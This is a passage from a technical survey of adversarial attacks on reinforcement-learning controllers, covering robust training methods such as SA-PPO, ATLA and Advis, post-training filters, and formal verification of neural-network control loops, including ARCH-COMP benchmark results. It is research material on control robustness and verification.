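| Move with probability 1/10 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss from every starting state. This could not happen in an ordinary decision process, where some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. The coin toss is only Zhang and colleagues' simplest example, and moving with probability 1/10 is better from all three states. How much randomness helps depends on the designer's goal. The random policies are best if only the worst starting state counts, but always staying has the highest average in the table, 66.7, if all three starting states are equally likely.

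The example also has no policy that is best from every starting state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, since always staying does. It would therefore have to stay whenever it observes S2 or S3. It would also have to stay on observing S1, because otherwise the attacker could show S1 in the other two states and reduce the return there. But then it would earn nothing from S1, where the coin toss earns 50. The designer can avoid this difficulty by deciding how much each starting state counts. The return weighted this way is a single number, and with finitely many states some policy maximises it.

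The theorem concerns only policies without memory. A controller that could see and remember its rewards could stay once and check whether it earned a point. If it did, the state must be S2 or S3, and the controller should keep staying. If not, the state must be S1, and the controller should move once and then stay. This strategy earns 99 points from S1 and 100 from the other two states, regardless of any false observations. Many trained controllers do not receive rewards when in use, and few plants are this predictable. But a controller with memory can sometimes infer the true state from the consequences of its actions, much as control engineers' detectors compare readings with a model.

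### How much a small change of action can cost

If false observations hardly change a controller's actions, they should not do much harm. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a bound:

largest loss of return ≤ αD, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward)

D is the largest shift in the controller's action probabilities that an allowed false state can cause. The measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. If the controller moves with probability 0.505 in the true state and 0.495 in the false one, the shift is 0.01. The bound justifies a training method that penalises such shifts.

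The constant α is very large for typical discount factors. With γ = 0.99, it is 19,802 times the largest reward. A shift of 0.01 then permits a loss of 198 times the largest reward, while the return itself can only lie between −100 and +100 times that reward. The bound thus allows nearly the whole possible range. If rewards are never negative, it becomes useless even sooner:

| Discount factor | α, for rewards between 0 and 1 | Largest possible loss | Shift beyond which the bound is useless |
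|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 182 | 10 | 5.5% |
| 0.99 | 19,802 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,998,002 | 1,000 | 0.05% |

The limits are strict for robots. If a controller adds normally distributed noise to a continuous action, a shift of 0.5% means that the average action changes by little more than 1% of the noise's standard deviation. If it adds no noise, any change in the action counts as a shift of 100%.

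In the three-state example, if the controller takes the rewarded action with probability 0.505 in every state, the shift between S1 and the other states is 0.01. The controller earns 50.5 without an attack and 49.5 under the worst attack. This is a loss of 1, while the bound allows a loss of up to 198.

The bound is much closer to the actual loss on another plant, where a robot earns 1 point per step until it falls off a cliff and nothing afterward. The robot never steps off on a correct reading, but on a false one it steps off with probability 0.01. The shift is 0.01 again, but now an attacker reduces the return from 100 to 50.3. If the probability is 0.0001, the loss is 0.98 and the bound is 1.98. For small shifts, the bound is only about twice the actual loss on this plant, so a bound that has to hold for every plant cannot be much lower.

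The two plants differ in whether a mistake can be undone. In the three-state example, the controller has the same chance of a reward after a wrong action as before it, but the robot cannot climb back up the cliff. Neither the discount factor nor the shift in the action probabilities reflects this difference. A useful guarantee for a particular machine therefore has to account for how the machine responds to a wrong action, which requires a model of the plant or many trials with it.

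## Trials of training methods meant to give robustness

Most controllers in the earlier attack experiments were trained without an attacker. Researchers have since developed training methods meant to make controllers robust to attack, and they usually test a method by attacking the trained controller. Most of these trials use the same simulated robots, Atari games and attack budgets as the earlier experiments.

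### Training on attacked observations

The simplest method comes from work on image classifiers. During training, an attacker perturbs some or all of the observations. The controller acts on the false observations, and the learning algorithm updates it from the resulting rewards as usual.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO controllers under the critic attack. A Hopper controller trained with attacks on half of its steps scored 174 when tested without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. One trained with attacks on every step scored 6. A DQN controller for Pong, trained with attacks on half of its frames, averaged 10 points without an attack and −21 under one.

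The collapse on Hopper probably resulted from details of that set-up. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues again trained a controller on Hopper with the critic attack, and it scored 2,755 when not under attack. But the strongest attack reduced its score to 291, compared with 636 for an undefended controller. They attribute this to the weakness of the attack used in training, since a controller that learns to withstand a weak attack may still fail under a strong one.

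### Penalising changes of action

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues proposed a different method, which they called SA-PPO (SA stands for "state-adversarial"). It trains on true observations but adds a penalty to the quantity that PPO minimises:

PPO loss + κ × total over visited states s of [max over ŝ in B(s) of ½(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))]

The bracketed term measures how far an allowed false state could move the average action, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The bound described earlier justifies the penalty, because it limits the loss of return if false states hardly change the controller's actions.

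The worst false state is hard to find. The bracketed term reaches its minimum of zero at ŝ = s, so its gradient is also zero there, and an ordinary gradient search starting from that point never moves. One remedy is to add random noise to each step of the search. Another is convex relaxation, which replaces the nonlinear parts of the network with simple upper and lower bounds. This gives a guaranteed limit on the change of action, but the limit is often pessimistic.

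For DQN controllers, which choose the action with the highest Q-value, the penalty in each state is

the larger of −c and [max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)]

Here a* is the preferred action in the true state and c is a small positive constant. Suppose two actions have values of 5.0 and 4.8, and a false state can shift each by 0.15. The second value could then exceed the first by up to 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1. If the first value were 6.0, the second would stay at least 0.9 below it, and with c below 0.9, widening the gap further would not reduce the penalty.

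The table gives the 2020 results under the strongest attack tried. The robots used the noisy search and the games used convex relaxation:

| Task | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Defended, no attack | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 733 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
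| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

Convex relaxation can also prove that no attack within the budget changes a given action. The action certification rate is the share of actions in the test episodes for which this proof succeeds. For SA-DQN it was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. The Pong and Freeway results are therefore guarantees for the tested episodes. The RoadRunner score did not fall under attack either, but more than half of the actions were not certified, so a better attack might still have lowered it. The Pong controller mentioned earlier, which kept its 21 points without any certified actions, was an SA-DQN controller trained with a gradient search instead of convex relaxation.

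### Stronger attackers and alternating training

The learned attacker of 2021 lowered the scores of SA-PPO controllers more than older attacks had. The Walker2d controller scored 2,908 against it, compared with 3,808 under robust Sarsa, and the Ant controller scored 2,511, compared with 3,412. These scores were still far above those of undefended controllers.

Zhang and colleagues then used the learned attacker for training, in a method called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). They train the controller against a frozen attacker, then train the attacker to lower the frozen controller's return, and repeat. The attacker therefore keeps adapting to the controller's current weaknesses.

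They also gave some controllers a memory. Under a fixed attacker, the controller receives only readings that depend on the true state, and earlier readings can help it work out what that state is. In their grid world, a controller with eight internal memory states earned almost the full reward against the attacker that had trapped the memoryless one. For the robots they used an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next.

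They trained 21 controllers for each combination of method and robot, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest under any attack:

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
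| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Without memory, ATLA did worse under attack than SA-PPO on all four robots, although the paper's text says that it did better on Hopper and Walker2d. Memory without an attacker in training did not help much either, and the Ant's score still fell to −513. Combining memory, an attacker in training and SA-PPO's penalty worked best on all four robots. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a network that overreacts to small changes, which the penalty mainly addresses, from a policy that would be risky even with a perfect network, which ATLA addresses.

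The director-and-actor attack by Sun and colleagues exposed further weaknesses. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* includes a retest of SA-PPO with 17 newly trained controllers per robot. On Walker2d, the median score was 2,775 under robust Sarsa, 3,356 under the 2021 learned attacker, and 997 under the director-and-actor attack. Sun and colleagues also used their attacker in alternating training. This variant, called PA-ATLA, had the best average score across the attacks they tried.

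### Training against an estimated worst case

Training an attacker alongside the controller takes more time and more interaction with the plant. Other methods instead estimate the worst case by calculation. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes two of these, RADIAL and WocaR, and introduces another, Advis.

Ordinary PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. RADIAL uses convex relaxation to bound how far an attacker could lower the probability of each good action or raise the probability of each bad one. It then trains the controller with these pessimistic probabilities, but considers each step separately.

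WocaR looks further ahead. It trains a second network to predict the return under attack by moving Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × min over â of Q(s′, â)

where â ranges over the actions that an attacker could induce in the next state. The controller learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value. WocaR also applies the SA penalty, with more weight in states where a wrong action would be costly.

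Advis needs no second network. It reuses episodes recorded without an attack and multiplies the return of each by

[probability of a(0) under attack / recorded probability of a(0)] × [the same ratio for a(1)] × …

This is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate how a different controller would have performed. It gives less weight to episodes that an attacker would make rarer. If an attack lowers the probability of every action by 10%, an episode of 10 steps gets a weight of 0.35, but one of 100 steps gets a weight of about 0.00003. Long episodes would therefore make the estimate very unstable, so Andam and colleagues use short stretches of each episode. They also raise the attack budget gradually during training.

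They tested six defences, using three training runs for each and 2,328 learned attackers per controller. Earlier trials had typically used between 30 and about 200. The cells again give the return without an attack and the lowest return under attack:

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 4,903 / 3,796 |
| RADIAL | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 4,054 / 4,028 |
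| ATLA | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 5,401 / 343 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 4,294 / 1,934 |
| WocaR | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 5,666 / −89 |
| Advis | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 4,781 / 4,111 |

Advis had the highest worst-case score on each robot, but it led RADIAL by only 2% on HalfCheetah and had the lowest normal score of the six on Hopper. With a batch size similar to the other methods', it took about 1.4 times as long to train as ordinary PPO, compared with 1.9 times for SA-PPO and 3.9 times for PA-ATLA. Andam and colleagues tested each method without the SA penalty that earlier researchers had often added, which may have put some of the older methods at a disadvantage.

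### Training against attacks on actions

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, considered an attacker who adds up to ε to each component of the controller's command. They train an ordinary value estimate and a pessimistic one, which moves towards

r + γ × min over δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ)

The controller then learns to do well by both estimates. If the two call for opposite changes to the network, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each change. Nie and colleagues combined the method with PPO and with TD3, an algorithm for controllers whose actions contain no randomness. They compared the TD3 version, OA-TD3, with an older method that trains an attacker at the same time, and ran each at least ten times. The cells give the return without an attack and under the strongest attack on actions:

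| Robot | Undefended TD3 | Older method | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

OA-TD3 increased return on every robot, both with and without an attack. On HalfCheetah, however, it lost 73% of its return under attack, compared with 70% for the undefended controller, so its higher return under attack came from better overall performance. The strongest attack in this trial used the same pessimistic value estimate as the defence. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning might find weaknesses that this estimate misses.

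### Filters added after training

Filtering an existing controller's observations takes fewer resources than training a controller for robustness. Mohan and colleagues tested such filters in RoAd-RL over 115,200 episodes of a lunar landing task and a motorway driving task. They averaged the return over several attack budgets and divided it by the return without an attack, so 1 means no loss.

In the landing task, a controller trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions, scored 0.59 under the most damaging attack. Averaging the last three observations raised the score to 0.75. In the driving task, the SAC controller scored about 1.00 under every attack, and the same averaging lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.55, perhaps because it makes the controller react late. A detector that replaced suspicious readings with older ones lowered the score to about 0.16.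 Mohan and colleagues describe averaging as consistently strong, but their driving results contradict this.

### Whether robustness costs normal performance

Training for robustness raised the normal score in some trials and lowered it in others. SA-PPO raised Humanoid's normal score by 26% in 2020 but lowered HalfCheetah's by 49% in 2021. OA-TD3 raised the normal score on all four robots.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports the largest losses in normal return. In this December 2025 trial, the researchers compared ordinary PPO with training that maximised only the return under the strongest attacker they could compute. Training against the attacker lowered the normal return by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. It raised the worst-case return in all four cases, and on Ant the increase was from −3,107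 to 1,648.

The paper attributes most of this loss to the difficulty of the search. If the best action in the true state is also the best in every false state the attacker may present, a controller that always picks the best action loses nothing under attack and is optimal with or without an attacker. But training has to pass through imperfect controllers first, and a strong attacker sharply lowers their return. The search then tends to stop at a cautious, mediocre controller that no small change improves. In a task with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting points led to such a controller.

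The proposed remedy, BARPO, uses a weaker attacker, which looks for the largest change in action instead of the lowest return, and adds the ordinary PPO objective. Its normal return was 20% above PPO's on Hopper and 7% below on Ant, and its worst-case returns were far higher than PPO's on all four robots. Adding the ordinary objective raised HalfCheetah's normal return from 1,412 to 4,997 even with the strongest attacker, which supports the view that most of the loss was avoidable.

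On other tasks, some loss of return may be unavoidable. In the three-state example described earlier, the attacker can make the controller confuse states that require different actions, and no controller without memory earns the full return both with and without an attack. A larger attack budget makes such confusion more likely.

The measured loss in normal score also depends on the baseline. Undefended PPO scored 7,117 on HalfCheetah in the 2021 trial but 5,048 in the 2025 one, so the 2025 SA-PPO controller, which scored 4,780, looks 33% worse than PPO by the first baseline and 5% worse by the second. On a task that PPO learns poorly, a penalty on abrupt changes of action may help it learn, which could explain the gain on Humanoid. With the largest penalty weight (κ) tried in 2021, the normal score on Hopper fell to 1,436. Researchers usually tune this weight for each task, so the published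 losses in normal score depend on how they balanced normal performance against robustness.

### What a score under attack can show

The true worst-case return may be lower than the lowest return under the attacks tried. The size of the gap depends on how well the attacks suit the controller. Andam and colleagues trained the director-and-actor attack with 432 different settings against each of six defences. Most of the settings that produced the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence did not do so against another. A tester who reuses settings that worked on an older defence may therefore overrate a new one.

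Mohan and colleagues computed their attacks on the controller alone, ignoring the filter. An attacker who knew that the filter averages three observations could hold the same false offset for three steps, and the offset would pass through at full strength. Their results therefore probably overstate how well filters protect the controller.

Averages over many attackers can also be misleading. In one comparison by Andam and colleagues, the controller with the best mean and median scores failed catastrophically under some attackers, while another had no such failures. On Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-PPO against the strongest 2% of attackers but worse on average over larger groups.

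Results also vary between trials of the same method. These are the lowest scores reported for SA-PPO:

| Trial | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,403 | 2,468 | Not tested |
| 2021 | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 |
| 2025 | 1,286 | 997 | 1,443 |
| 2026 | 1,129 | 401 | 3,796 |

If only the attacks had improved, the scores in each column would fall from top to bottom, but the researchers also trained new controllers each time, and the 2026 trial used a newer version of the simulator. Software errors may also contribute. Andam and colleagues found that the original SA-PPO code scaled the noise in its search incorrectly, so the search hardly moved away from the true state early in training. Later projects copied the code, including this error.

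Training runs with identical settings can also produce controllers of very different robustness. If one run in five produced a fragile controller, a set of three runs would contain no fragile controllers about half the time, and a set of 17 would contain none only about 2% of the time. Reporting the median run, as the 2021 and 2025 trials did, guards against a lucky result but leaves out the fragile controllers. An engineer who plans to use one particular controller therefore has to train attackers against that controller, which takes a lot of computation. The final round of attacks on Andam and colleagues' six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot.

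## Computer proofs that bound a controller's actions and future states

A controller that withstands every attack tried on it may still fail against a stronger one. A verifier is software that can rule this out by proving a statement about every observation in a region. The statement may concern a single action, for example that the steering angle stays below 5°. Statements about the closed loop, for example that a car stays in its lane for the next ten seconds, are much harder to prove.

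### Bounding one action

Many controllers are networks of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them are enough for a small controller:

u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

The action u rises from 0 to 1 as the reading x rises from −1 to 0, and it stays at 1 for larger readings. So u lies between 0 and 1 for any x between −1 and 1. A verifier has to prove this bound without testing each of the infinitely many readings in that range.

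The simplest method passes intervals through the network. The first neuron outputs something between 0 and 2 and the second something between 0 and 1, so the action u lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because an action of −1 would require x to be −1 in the first neuron and 1 in the second at the same time.

Linear bounds keep each neuron's output connected to x. Suppose the sum z that enters a neuron lies between l and h. If l and h are both positive, the neuron outputs z, and if both are negative, it outputs 0. If l is negative and h is positive, the neuron is undecided, and its output lies between two parallel lines:

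h/(h − l) × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h/(h − l) × (z − l)

In the example, the first neuron always outputs x + 1. The second is undecided, with l = −1 and h = 1, so its output lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. Subtraction gives

0.5x + 0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.5x + 1

Therefore, u lies between 0 and 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, and the lower bound is now exact. The parallel lines come from the Fast-Lin method. A related method, CROWN, can give the lower line any slope between 0 and 1, and a slope of 1 would make the upper bound exact too.

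In a larger network, the verifier works back from the output to the observation, replacing each undecided neuron with its lines. This gives a linear function a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b that never exceeds the true output. If each reading xᵢ can be off by up to εᵢ, the function's lowest value is its value at the observation minus the sum of all the |aᵢ|εᵢ, which the verifier can calculate without a search.

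If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier can split the region. For x between −1 and 0, the second neuron in the example outputs 0, so u = x + 1. For x between 0 and 1, it outputs x, so u = 1. Together the two pieces give the exact range of u. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier, α,β-CROWN, that automates this. To prove that a function F is positive throughout a box, it computes a linear lower bound on F and checks whether the bound's minimum is positive. If not, it cuts the box into pieces and repeats the test on each. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at the same time. The verifier reports that the statement is true, false, or unknown, for instance because time ran out.

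Splitting can take an extremely long time because every undecided neuron has two possible states, so 30 of them allow about a billion combinations. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) point out in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that finding exact output bounds is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Linear bounds without splitting are looser but fast to compute. Fast-Lin, for example, can check a network that recognises handwritten digits in under 0.2 seconds per image.

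### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

The action certification rates for SA-DQN came from proofs that an attack cannot change an action. But a controller has to act even when no such proof exists. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) proposed a rule for this case, called CARRL. It computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all possible true states and picks the action with the highest lower bound.

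Suppose a robot has two options, with these values:

| Action | Q-value at the observed state | Guaranteed range over all possible true states |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.9 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Turn | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

An ordinary DQN controller would go straight, while CARRL would turn. Everett and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse CARRL's choice can be than the best action for the true state. The limit is the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen action, here 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

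CARRL works with an existing DQN controller without retraining it. Lütjens and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that had to avoid another moving agent, using 500 episodes for each setting. Noise and attacks on the observed position caused more collisions, but CARRL reduced the number as the researchers raised the error it allowed for.

The guarantee covers only the network's estimate of the return, which the researchers assume is correct after training. The estimate also describes a future in which the controller observes the true state, so an attacker who keeps interfering could cause a larger loss than the limit suggests.

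The allowed error also has to be realistic. For a sensor with normally distributed noise, Everett and colleagues suggest allowing errors of up to two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of readings. But if the errors are independent, the chance that 100 readings in a row stay within this limit is only about 1%.

### Why bounds grow in a closed loop

A bound on one action does not show whether a car will hit a wall ten steps later, so engineers compute the reachable set. This set contains all the states that the closed loop can enter from given starting states under the allowed disturbances. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so they compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set does not touch the wall, the car cannot hit it. If it does, the result is unknown, because the car may never enter the overlapping states.

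The larger set can grow very quickly, even for a simple plant:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −0.5x(t)

The controller halves the state at every step. Suppose x starts somewhere between −1 and 1, so that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A program that stores only these two intervals adds them and concludes that the next state lies between −1.5 and 1.5. It has lost the information that u is always opposite in sign to x. The same error recurs at every step:

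| Steps | True range of x | Range computed from separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

After ten steps, the computed range is about 58 times as wide as it was at the start and 59,049 times as wide as the true range.

Linear bounds on the controller solve most of this problem. If a verifier has shown that a network's action always lies within e of −0.5x, the next state lies within e of 0.5x, so a range of ±r becomes ±(0.5r + e). Over many steps the range shrinks towards ±2e. The same calculation can include false readings, whose effects add up as in the one-dimensional loop described earlier.

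### Keeping track of the dependence

Verifiers preserve the connection between state and action in several ways. A zonotope describes every quantity in terms of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x = α and u = −0.5α, so their sum is exactly 0.5α. In several dimensions, a zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown, so it can take slanted shapes that a box cannot. If a plant rotates its state by 45° at each step, drawing a new upright box around the result each time widens the box by a factor of 1.41 per step, or 32 after ten steps. A zonotope avoids this widening because it rotates with the state. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the unknowns, which lets them describe curved sets.

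A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the remaining error. This suits plants whose equations contain sines or products. Only the error interval omits how the current state depends on the starting state, but this interval can grow with time. Cutting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the error. With a first-order polynomial and a smooth plant, halving the width of a piece reduces the error of one step about fourfold, but halving the range of each of six variables produces 64 pieces.

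Backward analysis starts from the unsafe states and finds all the states from which the loop could enter them. In the example, the next state is at least 1 only if 0.5x ≥ 1, so x must be at least 2. Two steps before reaching 1, the state must be at least 4. A starting set between −1 and 1 contains no such state. The calculation treats each state together with the action chosen there, so it doesn't pair a state with the wrong action. Neural networks again require approximations, whose errors accumulate as the calculation moves further back. Engineers can also combine forward and backward analysis so that each covers only part of the time period.

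### Attacks that never stop

Most reachable-set calculations cover a fixed number of steps. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) instead look for an invariant set, a set of states that the loop never leaves even if an attacker perturbs every reading forever. They assume a linear plant with a bounded modelling error.

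The argument follows the signals once around the loop, assuming that all readings so far have stayed within some limit. A network verifier bounds the controller's actions, and the plant's equations bound the readings that these actions and the attacker's perturbations can cause next. If the new bound is no larger than the original limit, no reading can be the first to exceed it. If it is larger, the algorithm raises the limit and repeats the calculation.

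This method can succeed where the small-gain theorem fails. The plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) magnifies its input by up to 2, so the theorem requires a controller with a Lipschitz constant below 0.5. Consider a controller that outputs its reading, capped at 0.1 in either direction. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. But if the state starts at zero, actions of at most 0.1 can never push it beyond 0.2 in either direction. The loop isn't stable, because small deviations from zero grow by 50% at each step, but the state remains bounded. Wang and colleagues also prove boundedness, not stability.

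They tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The controller had 16 neurons in each hidden layer, and the attacker could falsify only the reading of the pole's angle. Because the plant is unstable, they first approximated the network with a stabilising linear controller and then bounded the difference between the two. With their method, they could certify false offsets of up to about 0.074° while the pole stayed within 0.7° of upright. This was 5.3 times the 0.014° they could certify with a Lipschitz bound. They estimated the Lipschitz constant from samples, which can make the estimate too low, so the true advantage of their method may be greater.

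The same calculations helped the researchers design an attack. With offsets of up to 0.07°, a million steps of random perturbation moved the pole by at most 0.073°, while offsets timed to the control loop's natural oscillation moved it by 0.44°. For small offsets, the attack did almost as much harm as the certificate allowed, so the certificate was nearly exact. For some larger offsets, the researchers could neither prove safety nor cause a failure.

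### The smallest error that causes a failure

*Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) computes the smallest error in the readings that can lead to a failure, instead of fixing a limit on that error in advance. The method applies to controllers that choose from a few discrete actions. It builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. For every action the controller wouldn't normally take, a network verifier finds the smallest error that would make the controller take it.

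The error that a path requires is the largest error at any of its steps. If three steps need errors of 0, 0.4% and 0.1%, an attacker with a budget of 0.4% can force the whole path. The search always extends the path that needs the least error, so the first path to reach a failure is the one an attacker can force with the smallest error. If the search stops early, the error level it has reached is still a certificate, because no smaller error can cause a failure within the steps considered.

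They applied the method to four simulated tasks. The errors are percentages of each reading's range, and each figure is the lowest for any starting state they tried:

| Task | Possible actions | Smallest error that causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander: land a spacecraft | 4 | 0.1% |
| ACAS Xu: avoid another aircraft | 5 | 0.6% |
| Cart Pole: balance a pole | 2 | 1.6% |
| Dubins Rejoin: join a flight formation | 16 | 7.2% |

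ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the networks in this test approximate its large table of advice. An error of 0.6% corresponds to about 385 feet in the distance to the other aircraft and 2.3° in the angles. When Krish and colleagues allowed errors in only one reading, distance errors below 10% never caused a collision, but an error of about 5° in one of the angles was enough to cause one. An engineer could use such results to decide which sensor to protect first.

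For the aircraft, the researchers searched backward from each collision until they found a safe starting point. For Cart Pole, they searched forward and stopped after 15 steps, about 0.3 seconds. The number of possible paths grows too quickly for long searches. Over 15 steps, two actions give 32,768 paths, and 16 actions give more than a billion billion. The guarantee also applies separately to each starting state, so an untested state might fail with a smaller error.

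The exact minimum provides a standard for judging ordinary attacks. In Cart Pole, starting from a state where an error of 1.6% was enough, the learned attacker that Zhang and colleagues developed in 2021 first succeeded at 1.65% and succeeded every time at 2.5%. The attack by Lin and colleagues, which uses a simple rule to choose when to strike, needed more than 10%. Relying on the simpler attack would have meant overestimating the controller's tolerance more than sixfold. The learned attacker came close to the minimum, but Cart Pole is only one small task.

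### What current tools can prove

Developers of verifiers compare their tools on closed-loop problems in an annual competition, ARCH-COMP. The 2025 and 2026 editions used the same 12 benchmarks. The table shows what each involves, based on Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. "Verified" means that at least one tool proved the required property, and "falsified" means that a tool found a violation. The widths are in each benchmark's own units:

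| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Time covered | Width of the starting set | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 20 for the lead car's position, at most 1 for the rest | Verified |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 × 20 for two of three controllers | 5 or 20 s | 0.02 to 0.1 | Verified |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 0.01 to 0.05 | Verified |
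| Aircraft avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 5 × 20, nine networks | 10 s | 4 feet in relative altitude, four climb rates | 3 cases verified, 5 falsified |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Not stated | 1 s | 0.175 and 0.2 | Verified |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Not stated | 0.4 or 1 s | 0.3 | One controller verified, one falsified |
| Airplane | 12 | Not stated | 2 s | 1 in six variables | Falsified |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | 0.01 | Verified |
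| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 0.8 in six variables | Verified |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | 36 in position, 0.56 in speed | Unknown |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 0.2 in position | Both controllers verified |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Not stated | 10 s | 0.1 or 0.2 | Verified only for a smaller starting set |

Every controller had fewer than a thousand neurons, at most five hidden layers and at most 12 inputs. Verifiers can handle much larger networks if they don't also have to bound the plant's future states.

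Tools perform very differently on the same problem. For the quadrotor, CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, finished the proof in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models, cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach, which combines Taylor models with zonotopes, succeeded only after its developers made the starting set 100 times narrower in each of six variables, reducing its volume to a trillionth of the original.

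Docking is difficult to verify partly because the starting set leaves almost no room for approximation errors. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that decreases as it approaches its target. At the closest corner of the starting set, the limit is 0.403 and the fastest starting speed is 0.396, so a 2% overestimate is enough to make the proof fail even if the controller is safe. JuliaReach's developers could verify the controller after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit, but CORA's computed set also became excessively large over time.

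For the cart and pole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof over 10 seconds must cover 500 consecutive decisions. It must also show that the position, the angle and the rate of rotation all end up within 0.001 of zero. CORA's developers obtained this proof only after reducing the starting range of each variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

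Training can make a controller easier to verify. The navigation benchmark has one ordinary controller and one that its developers trained on sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified the ordinary controller in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one.

The tools made little progress between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Five tools took part in 2025, and the results were already very similar to those of 2024 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). Four of them returned in 2026 with essentially the same results. The largest change was that JuliaReach verified one double-pendulum controller in 14 minutes instead of 40.

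### What these proofs assume

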